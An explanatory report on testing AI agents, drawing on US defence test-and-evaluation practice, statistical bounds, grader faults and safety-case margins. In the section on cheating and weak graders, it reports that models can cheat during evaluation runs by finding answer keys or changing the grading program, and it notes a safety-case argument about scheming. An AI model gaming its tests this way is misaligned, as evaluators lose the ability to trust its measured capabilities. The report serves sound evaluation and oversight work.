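A system that fails all 100 of its attempts may still have some chance of success. If that chance were 3%, all 100 independent attempts would fail with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no successes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. For *n* attempts, the bound is roughly 3/*n*:

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could be as high as |
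|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A 3% chance of success per attempt offers little reassurance if an attacker can recognise a success, because 100 attempts would produce at least one about 95% of the time.

The bound also requires independent attempts. If the 100 attempts are ten runs on each of ten tasks, and the system always gets the same result on the same task, the evaluator has only ten independent results. The bound on the share of similar tasks the system can do is then 26%. Different tasks can also be too similar to count separately. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray observe that test prompts are often not independent and propose a hierarchical model that groups similar ones.

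Zero successes in one configuration don't bound the success rate of any other. Testing more configurations helps, but a bound that covers all of them at once is looser than a bound for one. If 20 configurations each fail all 100 independent attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that all 20 success rates are below about 6%.

### Cheating, leaked answers and weak graders

More runs can't correct an error that occurs in every run. Suppose a scaffold's stored notes contain the answers to 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and the system would solve 30% of the others. It would score about 44% however often the evaluator repeated the test, so the result would look reliable. To catch this kind of error, the evaluator can read the scaffold's code and test the system on tasks written after the scaffold was finished.

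A model can also cheat during a run, for example by finding the answer key or changing the program that grades its work. How evaluators score these runs can affect the result more than sampling error does. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR warned that the figures were not robust.

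A run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underestimate the model and counting it as a success may overestimate it. It is best to close the loophole and run the task again. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should publish the score calculated both ways, and should claim that the model can't do the tasks only if the higher score supports that claim.

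*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes ComtradeBench, a benchmark with faults in both its scaffold and its grader. An agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

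The script did so well because the benchmark's scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the records, leaving the models almost nothing to decide. The high scores showed that these systems could do the job, but they were no evidence about the models.

The grader checked the format of each submission and the agent's report on its own work, but did not compare the records with the right answers. When Zhang and colleagues submitted invented records with a consistent report, the grader gave them 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy report got 0.648.

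Zhang and colleagues then made the models responsible for the whole job and graded the records against the right answers. With both changes, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Neither change was enough alone, because all the models tied under either grader with the original scaffold, and a model that did the work badly could still get a high score from the original grader. The models that scored zero may have failed only at writing out the long list of records.

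The repaired test also showed that a model's average score can be a poor guide to its dependability. GPT-4o had the fifth-highest average but scored zero in its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

Before a large test, an evaluator can cheaply check for both faults by running the scaffold with a simple script in place of the model, and by giving the grader an empty answer, an invented one and a correct one. If the grader is a language model, the evaluator also needs to measure its error rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against the common practice of running statistics directly on a judge model's raw scores, and the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* offers a framework for assessing such judges.

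With *t* and *f* again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that a grader accepts, the true success rate is

(measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If a grader accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, a measured success rate of 6.9% corresponds to a true rate of 2%. But if the grader really accepts 3% of wrong answers, the true rate is 4%, and if it accepts 6.9%, the system may never have succeeded. When successes are this rare, it is safer for a person to check every answer the grader accepted and a sample of those it rejected.

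## Learning from developmental and operational testing in defence

The US Department of Defense has spent decades trying to use tests of parts to predict how complicated systems will perform. A new armoured vehicle combines an engine, radios, sensors and weapons, often from different companies, and a crew has to use all of them at once. The department tests such systems in two main stages, and its records give some idea of how often a system passes the first stage but falls short in the second.

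### Two stages of testing

*Developmental testing* checks whether the parts, and later the assembled system, meet their specifications. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes it as a mixture of component tests, simulation and engineering tests of the system. Contractors do much of the early work, beginning with components and subsystems. Testers usually control the conditions, which makes it easier to trace a fault to its cause.

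*Operational testing* examines whether troops can carry out a mission with the system. The system runs alongside the other equipment it will depend on, perhaps for the first and only time before it enters service. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. The definition also covers tests of a "key component", so an operational test doesn't have to involve a complete weapon.

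Effectiveness and suitability are separate judgements. A system is *effective* if it can accomplish its mission when all its parts are working. It is *suitable* if it works when people need it, and if they can maintain, supply and learn to use it. A radio that reaches every unit but breaks down daily is effective but unsuitable.

Agent benchmarks often mix effectiveness with reliability. In the GAIA study, the largest gap between scaffolds halved when the researchers counted runs spoiled by a faulty interface as failures. Counting those runs gives a result closer to what a user would have experienced at the time, but leaving them out comes closer to measuring effectiveness.

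### Why Congress created a separate office

Until 1983, each US military service largely planned, ran and judged its own operational tests. Some of the testers worked under the organisations developing the weapons. A 1971 law required the Department of Defense to report operational test results to Congress, and the department told the services to assign operational testing to commands independent of the developers. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) says the Senate voted 91 to 5 in favour, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam.

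The National Research Council attributes the problem to incentives. Managers win promotion by getting their programme to its next milestone, so they have reason to keep to the schedule and leave faults to be fixed later. They also have reason to withhold bad results from legislators who might cancel the programme, and the council says this temptation was a primary motive for creating the office. A programme in serious trouble also tends to spend its money on development and may end up with the smallest testing budget.

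The programme manager's representatives can influence even the count of failures. After a test, they join the testers in a "scoring conference" of about six to eight people that decides which apparent failures should count. Such decisions can also matter a lot for AI systems. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted runs with cheating.

The rules in the U.S. Code respond to these incentives quite directly:

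- A major weapon system can't go beyond low-rate production, a small first run, until its initial operational test is complete.
- The Director must approve the test plan in writing beforehand, including its funding, and decides how many units the department buys for testing.
- The contractor's employees may not take part in conducting the test, unless the department plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat.
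- A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance.
- A study based only on computer modelling, simulation or design documents doesn't count as an operational test.

Afterwards, the Director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether it confirmed that the items tested are effective and suitable. The Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees receive the same text. The Director and the Director's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. They may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it.

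Full production has to wait for this report, but the section does not require a favourable report, so officials can read that a system is unsuitable and still buy it.

Legal independence also did not guarantee independent work. In 1987 Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO), found that DOT&E had copied many of its assessments verbatim from the services' own documents and had observed too few tests in person. DOT&E officials agreed and blamed a shortage of staff. By 1998 DOT&E relied less on the services' documents.

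### How often systems fall short in the field

Most of the published figures concern reliability, a part of suitability. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) collects several of them:

| What was counted | Period | Share that missed the reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 170 systems overseen by DOT&E | From 1985 | 30% |
| Tests of the most expensive programmes | 1985–1990 | 59% |
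| Tests of the most expensive programmes | 1996–2000 | 80% |
| The Army's most expensive programmes | 1997–2006 | About 67% |
| 52 systems reported to Congress | 2006–2011 | 50% |
| 15 systems | Fiscal year 2011 | 60% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the others. It may count systems as passing if they failed one test and passed a later one. But even 30% is a high failure rate for systems that had already been through years of testing and several formal reviews.

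These figures don't directly measure how well developmental tests predict operational results, because the council doesn't compare the two results for each system. Some managers may have known that their system would fall short but sent it to operational testing anyway to keep to the schedule. If so, the developmental tests correctly predicted those failures.

Luck also matters when tests are short. Suppose a vehicle must average 1,000 miles between failures, and it passes a 3,000-mile test if it breaks down no more than three times. A vehicle that exactly meets the requirement will fail the test about 35% of the time. One that is twice as reliable as required will fail about 7% of the time, and one that is half as reliable as required will pass about 15% of the time. So if at least half of a large group of systems fail their tests, few of them probably had much margin.

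Frank Kendall, then the department's acting head of acquisition, told the council that the poor results after the mid-1990s were due to reforms in those years. The reforms abolished sets of military standards, ended the role of the Secretary's office in overseeing reliability and developmental testing, and severely cut programme office staff. The timing fits his explanation, although weapons also became more complex over the same period.

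When developing the F-22A fighter, the Department of Defense chose to concentrate money on requirements other than reliability. After seven years of production, the Air Force had to find an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems and help the aircraft meet its basic reliability requirements. Even small improvements in reliability can save a lot of money over a system's life. For one of two Seahawk helicopter models, another 2.4 hours between failures would have saved an estimated $592 million over 20 years.

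DOT&E judged 30% of the 52 systems in the table's fifth row unsuitable, but none was cancelled. The test reports may still have led to repairs, and cancelling a system over a repairable fault would often be wasteful. But a buyer could not safely assume that every system in service had passed its operational test.

### Combining data from both stages

Operational tests are expensive, so they produce little data, while developmental tests produce a lot of data under less realistic conditions. Analysts can use both if they estimate how much worse systems do in the field. The hierarchical models described earlier are well suited to this.

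This example uses an invented truck with four variants. Each variant drove 10,000 miles in developmental testing. The fourth column shows how many failures each variant would have had in the operational test if it had kept failing at its developmental-test rate.

| Variant | Developmental failures | Operational miles | Failures expected | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 4 |
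| B | 8 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 2,000 | 2.4 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

Variant D had no failures in 1,000 miles of operational testing. From that test alone, an analyst can be 95% confident only that D will average more than about 330 miles between failures in service. Combining all of D's test miles gives five failures in 11,000 miles, or one every 2,200, but this assumes that D fails at the same rate on the test track as in the field.

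The other variants had 12 failures in the field where their developmental results predicted 6, so field use roughly doubled the failure rate. Doubling D's developmental rate gives one failure every 1,000 miles. A hierarchical model then adjusts this estimate because D had no failures in the field. If the analyst thinks D's multiplier could plausibly differ from 2 by about 1 in either direction, the estimated multiplier falls to 1.6, or one failure every 1,250 miles. (This assumes a gamma distribution, a common choice for failure rates, and ignores the uncertainty in the developmental results.) The truck would therefore miss a 1,500-mile requirement under the hierarchical model, though it would meet it under simple pooling.

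The method assumes that field conditions affect D much as they affect the other variants. If D is the only variant with delicate electronics, and the operational test is in a desert, its multiplier could be far higher. The additive formula for models and scaffolds relies on the same assumption and can fail for the same reason.

An evaluator of AI systems could do something similar with log-odds. Suppose several agents solve about 80% of benchmark tasks but only 60% of comparable tasks when ordinary staff use them, a fall of 0.98 in log-odds. For a new agent that scores 90% on the benchmark, the same fall predicts about 77% when staff use it. A short trial with the new agent would show whether it is an exception. Without any staff trials of the earlier agents, the evaluator would have no basis for choosing the size of the correction.

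Defence testers were slow to adopt modern statistical methods. The council recommended them in 1998, but a later director wrote in a DOT&E report that operational testers did not fully adopt them until he issued instructions early in his tenure.

### Faults found too late

The main practical objection to operational testing is that it comes near the end of development, when the design is mostly settled. Fixing a serious fault then can mean a long delay and an expensive redesign, and the changes can create new faults. The National Research Council observed in 1998 that many officials had come to see operational testing as a final series of events that a system either passes or fails. It called the US Department of Defense's use of these tests incoherent.

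The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2008 that no amount of testing would make up for failing to plan for reliability from the start.

The usual response is *integrated testing*. Operational testers join the programme early, developmental tests include some realistic missions, and both groups of testers use the same data. A soldier who tries an early prototype may discover that nobody can reach a switch while wearing gloves, when moving it still costs almost nothing. The services were already pursuing integrated testing in the 1990s, with the council's support.

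Progress since then has been limited. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the department's test policies. It called for both kinds of tester to contribute to acquisition plans, for test plans that change as the system does, and for ongoing feedback from users. The department fully agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. According to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the department had not carried out any of them by August 2026.

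Involving testers early also creates difficulties. Missions that engineers have used to find and fix problems become development tasks, so testers have to reserve others for the final test. They also have to stay willing to criticise a system they helped to improve. Because the law distinguishes between advising on developmental tests and being responsible for them, testers can take part in integrated testing without having to judge their own work.

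### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support within a week. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his reasons. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

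The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The lawmakers' letter gives a starting figure of 126, citing the same audit. A defence official said 82 civilians were actually working there.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, and others had merged or been cancelled. The number of programmes per civilian position still rose, from about 3.0 before the cuts to about 3.8 in January 2026, based on GAO's table of positions. This comparison leaves out the lost contractors, so it probably understates the increase in workload per person.

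GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months because an outside contractor managed the data and its contract had stopped.

Hegseth argues more broadly for speed. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (2026) quotes him: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, since troops who wait years for a thoroughly tested weapon have to fight with an older one. A supporter of the cuts could also argue that the office's verdicts had rarely stopped a programme.

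Critics reply that independent testing is most needed on the faster routes. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps. Its staff feared the services might use this route to avoid the legal testing requirements. Congress has since told the department to request enough money for the office to do its job.

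GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not report any cases. It is too early to conclude much from this, because a fault that testers missed in 2025 might not appear until the weapon has been in service for years. The 1987 audit is better evidence of what understaffing can do, since it found testers relying on reports from the people they were supposed to check.

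Outsiders now have less information for settling the argument. On 30 July 2026 the office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that requires a military-standard access card. The department said adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, but the reports had been public for years, and the watchdog group POGO (2026) has already posted an archive of them. Senator Warren and other lawmakers want the reports restored, and argue that secrecy makes the faults less likely to be fixed.

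### What carries over to AI systems

The two sections of law described above, as in force at the end of 2022, don't mention AI. A major weapon system that contains AI therefore has to meet the same test requirements as any other. The rule against relying on simulation alone is especially relevant to AI agents, because their benchmarks often run in simulated shops, offices or computer networks. Under the defence standard, a score from such a benchmark would be developmental evidence, however realistic the tasks.

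The rule on independence is easy to copy for AI systems outside defence. The developer's staff would not run the final test or decide how to score it, unless they will also operate the product for customers. The rule needs one adjustment when the claim is that a system cannot do something. The developer often knows best how to get a high score from its model, so excluding it entirely could make the system look weaker than it is. The developer can tune the configuration first and then hand over a frozen copy for others to test. The testers also need direct access to run logs and settings. The Director has a legal right to the department's records, but an outside evaluator of an AI system usually depends on the developer's cooperation for access.

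Realistic users are just as important for a buyer. GPT-5 ended many of METR's Codex runs by offering help. In an operational test, an ordinary programmer would have been there to accept, but might also have given vague instructions or approved a bad change. A test of an inability claim needs expert users instead, for the reasons given earlier.

Defence testers try to use equipment that represents what the troops will receive. The AI equivalent is the product as sold, with its actual instructions, tools, spending limits and safeguards. Evaluators can often get this by opening an ordinary account.

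A limited release can serve as the gate, as low-rate production does for a weapon. A few customers use the system while independent testers study it, and the developer waits for the testers' report before releasing it more widely. The experience with the 52 systems suggests that a developer should say beforehand what it will do if the report is bad. The gate is weaker for a model with published weights, because the developer can't take back the first copies.

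The comparison with defence testing is less useful where it depends on a fixed design. A fighter aircraft changes over its life, but the version tested will still resemble the one in service a year later. An AI product can have a new model, a shorter context window and different tools within a month, and the company may not announce every change. A single large test before release would soon be out of date, so AI systems need rules on when to test again. Short, repeated tests suit them better, and these are inexpensive because a software agent can attempt a task hundreds of times. Realistic trials are still expensive because they need human users.

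A weapon also has a known mission. Officials write down what it must do, for whom and against which threats, and testers build their scenarios from that. A general-purpose agent may draft contracts in one office and manage servers in another, so no set of missions can represent all its uses. An operational test can still support a claim about a particular use. A hospital can find out whether an agent helps its own staff schedule operations, but a bank can't learn much from the result about how the agent would handle fraud checks.

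The Department of Defense is usually the only American buyer of the weapons it orders, so it can make testing a condition of the purchase. By law, the cost of the test comes out of the programme's budget. Most customers for AI systems are too small to demand testing, and each would be paying for evidence that also benefits the others. Large buyers such as governments and hospital groups could share the cost of a test or make one a condition of a contract. When the concern is misuse by a third party, the public has no contract with the developer, so only regulation or the developer's own commitments can make testing a requirement.

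## Turning test results into a claim about the whole system

Even a well-run independent test gives results only for the configurations that the testers ran. A developer who wants to claim more than that, for example that a system can't do a harmful task, should put four things in writing:

1. the configurations it tested, with their budgets and scores
2. the configurations whose scores it only predicted, and the formula it used
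3. the margin between those scores and the danger threshold, and what the margin has to cover
4. the changes after which the claim no longer holds.

Readers can judge a claim by looking for the same four things. The margin is usually the hardest to justify because it has to cover systems that nobody has built yet.

### Margins for later improvements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for the improvements that a margin has to allow for. They measured the benefit of a new tool, prompt or scaffold by how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same benefit. If an enhanced model does as well as a plain one trained with five times the compute, the enhancement has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 5. Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator,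 a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many above 20. The extra training for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, so many people could afford it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers start protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

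The survey was not a good basis for one fixed buffer. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual figures, which they derived from other people's results, and the gains varied enormously between tasks. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on instruction-following tests as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. The survey also did not establish how much several enhancements would add when combined.

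A gain in compute is also hard to convert into a test score. Suppose a model scores 11%, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1 to its log-odds of success. A fivefold gain then raises the score to 20%, and a twentyfold gain raises it to 31%. But if each tenfold increase adds 2, the fivefold gain alone raises the score to 33%.

Later results make a fixed margin even harder to defend. In the scaffold comparisons described earlier, switching to Claude Code multiplied the odds of success on CORE-Bench by 0.7 for Opus 4.1 and by 4.9 for Opus 4.5. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness multiplied GPT-6 Astra's odds at low effort by about 230. Reasoning models add another difficulty because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, users can often improve their results just by paying for more computation.

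A developer could instead base the margin on how accurate its past forecasts were. The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) calls for a margin that allows for uncertainty, and lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one example, along with later improvements and weak elicitation. Ge and colleagues' forecasts for new pairings of model and scaffold missed by 0.79 in log-odds on average. With a miss of that size, the true rate could be 21% when the forecast was 11%, and many misses will be larger than the average.

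### What safety-case templates do about later improvements

Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators keep improving prompts, scaffolds and training until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. Evaluators would also watch public leaderboards to see which enhancements others use on similar models. They can't find every enhancement this way, since some builders keep their methods secret and a government may have private training data. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend a conservative threshold, so that a moderate improvement after release doesn't make the model dangerous.

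Their template relies on monitoring after release to deal with new kinds of cyberattack, which nobody can list in advance. It includes procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the system offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

*Safety Cases* assumes that testers probably won't find the best scaffold for a task. It says developers can either show a margin large enough that better scaffolds are unlikely to make the model dangerous, or monitor progress in scaffolds and withdraw the model if necessary. Monitoring only works if the developer has kept the weights secure.

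To measure the margin, *Safety Cases* suggests testing the model on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. If the model can do only the easier versions, it seems to be far from able to do the real task. This inference is reasonable when the model is limited by its general ability. But a single tool can supply the one step that makes the real task hard, so the developer should also screen the task for such tools, as described earlier.

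Some newer work relies less on inability alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) assesses a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. One branch of the case is an argument that the AI can't cause harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) because it lacks stealth and awareness of its situation. This doesn't prove that every route to harm requires those abilities, so the full case covers the routes separately and adds controls.

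The same paper endorses the usual engineering practice of including safety cases for components in a larger case for the whole application. Someone then has to check that the conditions assumed for each component still hold in the application. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition in which a safety case covers "a given application in a given operating environment", and developers maintain it until the system is decommissioned. A claim that a model is safe however people use it is much broader.

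### An example with one tool untested

Suppose a developer has 200 held-out tasks that stand in for a harmful one, and has set the danger threshold at 20%. It runs its model once on each task in each of four scaffolds, with the same budget, but hasn't tried a solver that anyone can download.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved, of 200 | Score | Increase in odds that would reach 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 8 | 4% | 6.0 times |
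| A | 6 | 3% | 8.1 times |
| B | 12 | 6% | 3.9 times |
| C | 22 | 11% | 2.0 times |

If the developer published only the 4%, readers would think the odds of success had to rise sixfold before the model became dangerous, when in scaffold C they only have to double.

The developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 17% in all four configurations. If the same percentages had come from 100 tasks instead of 200, the bound would have been about 20%, and the developer couldn't have ruled out that scaffold C was already at the threshold.

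The developer can't extend this bound to other scaffolds. If these four scaffolds were chosen at random from a population whose scores follow a bell curve in log-odds, the next one would have about a 6% chance of scoring above 20%. But that estimate is based on only four scores, and an attacker would look for a good scaffold rather than choose one at random.

The solver is a bigger worry. In the theorem-translation experiment by Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, adding one tool to the bare model multiplied the odds of success by 6.4, 2.0 or 1.3, depending on the tool. The same factors would raise scaffold C's score to 44%, 20% or 14%. These figures show that the solver could easily use up the margin, but they aren't a forecast, because translating theorems may have little in common with the harmful task.

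The most valuable next test is therefore to run the solver in scaffold C. Testing it in the developer's scaffold might be easier but could mislead. If the solver raised the score there from 4% to 8%, the system would still look safe, yet the same change in odds would raise scaffold C's score from 11% to just over 20%. Repeating the earlier tests would provide no information about the solver.

If the new score is close to 11%, the developer can add this configuration to its list. If it is 16%, the true rate could still be as high as 21%, so the developer needs to test on more tasks before claiming that the rate is below the threshold. If it is 30%, the developer has to drop the inability claim and argue from safeguards instead.

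Before that test, the developer could defend a statement like this one:

> In four named scaffolds, with the listed tools and 10 million tokens per task, the model solved 3% to 11% of 200 held-out tasks. We are 95% confident that it would solve fewer than 17% of similar tasks in any of the four. We have not tested the model with the solver, and we make no prediction for that combination or for other scaffolds. This statement no longer applies if we raise the token limit, add a tool or publish the weights.

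This statement doesn't mean that the model is incapable of the harmful task. If the decision to release depends on the model being incapable of it, the developer hasn't yet justified the release.

### When to test again

A lapse clause should cover at least five kinds of change. The EU code names some of them as reasons for a developer to update its report to the regulator, and covers others less directly:

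| Change | Useful retest | Treatment in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | The new scaffold with the strongest known tools | Covered as a change in how AI systems use the model |
| New tool | The tool in the strongest scaffold | Named |
| Larger budget | The strongest configuration at the new limit | Named, as more computation at inference |
| New partner model | The two models together | Other AI models count as tools |
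| Published weights | Further training and a wide search, before publication | Not named, though the code lists release strategy as a source of risk |

Some of these changes happen without the developer doing anything. If the price of computation halves, an attacker can buy twice as much with the same money, and an outsider can publish a better scaffold at any time. The code partly allows for this, because under it developers should also update their reports when outside developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

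Samwald and colleagues also require something close to a lapse clause. The developer's report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and the developer should update the report if one of those conditions occurs. If the developer changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update reports on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed.

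Much still depends on the developer's judgement, because the duty to update between those dates applies when the developer has reason to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". A number fixed in advance would leave less room for argument. In the example above, the odds in scaffold C need only double to reach the threshold, so the developer could promise to retest whenever someone reports that a new scaffold or tool has raised a similar model's odds by 50% on a related benchmark.

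Company policies vary in how specific their triggers are. Google DeepMind's framework says the company may test more often, or lower its alert threshold, if progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework only 25% for its treatment of later enhancements, partly because the framework doesn't explain how the company sets the buffer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to continually reassessing safeguards, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that the company plans frequent tests that take few resources and occasional thorough ones.

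Anthropic's earlier rule called for a new assessment after six months' worth of elicitation improvements, which was an unusual trigger. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has rules on the timing of Risk Reports and on outside review.

### Gating on models or on systems

A *gate* is a rule that stops development or release until the developer meets a condition. The first version of Anthropic's policy was a gate on models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Other companies adopted similar rules, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds.

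The case for gating on the model is largely practical. The weights are one stable object, and the developer can test them before anyone else has access. Thousands of companies may build products on the same model and change them every month, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the code's chairs assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. An attacker would never submit a homemade system for approval, so the model's release may be the last chance to prevent misuse.

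A gate on the model can also work before there is a product to test. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI said this had made stronger safeguards during training more urgent. A rule that applied only to finished systems would have taken effect too late to prompt those safeguards.

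The case for gating on systems is that systems cause harm, and the same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. For example, GPT-6 Astra's response to a CAPTCHA depended on the scaffold. Gating on the model can also be too strict. If a model is dangerous only with a particular tool and an unlimited budget, a hospital that uses it with neither has little reason to give it up. The hospital's own system, with its real permissions and safeguards, is also much easier to test than every system someone might build.

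The EU code combines the two approaches. It applies to providers of models, not systems, but the provider has to consider the software and computing power that people could foreseeably use with the model. Its definition of "model" also includes versions with access to different tools. So the decision to proceed is about the model, but much of the evidence for it has to come from complete configurations.

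This arrangement seems right for misuse, because only the developer can be required to test anything before an attacker gets access. The developer still has to test strong configurations and keep a margin. For accidents in ordinary use, a gate on the deployed system makes more sense, because the operator controls the tools and permissions and can test the exact combination its staff will use.

Neither gate works well for a system that combines models from different companies. Each developer can test its model with the partner models available at the time, but a better partner may go on sale a month later, and it is unclear which company should then test the pair. A government institute with access to both models would be better placed to test them together.
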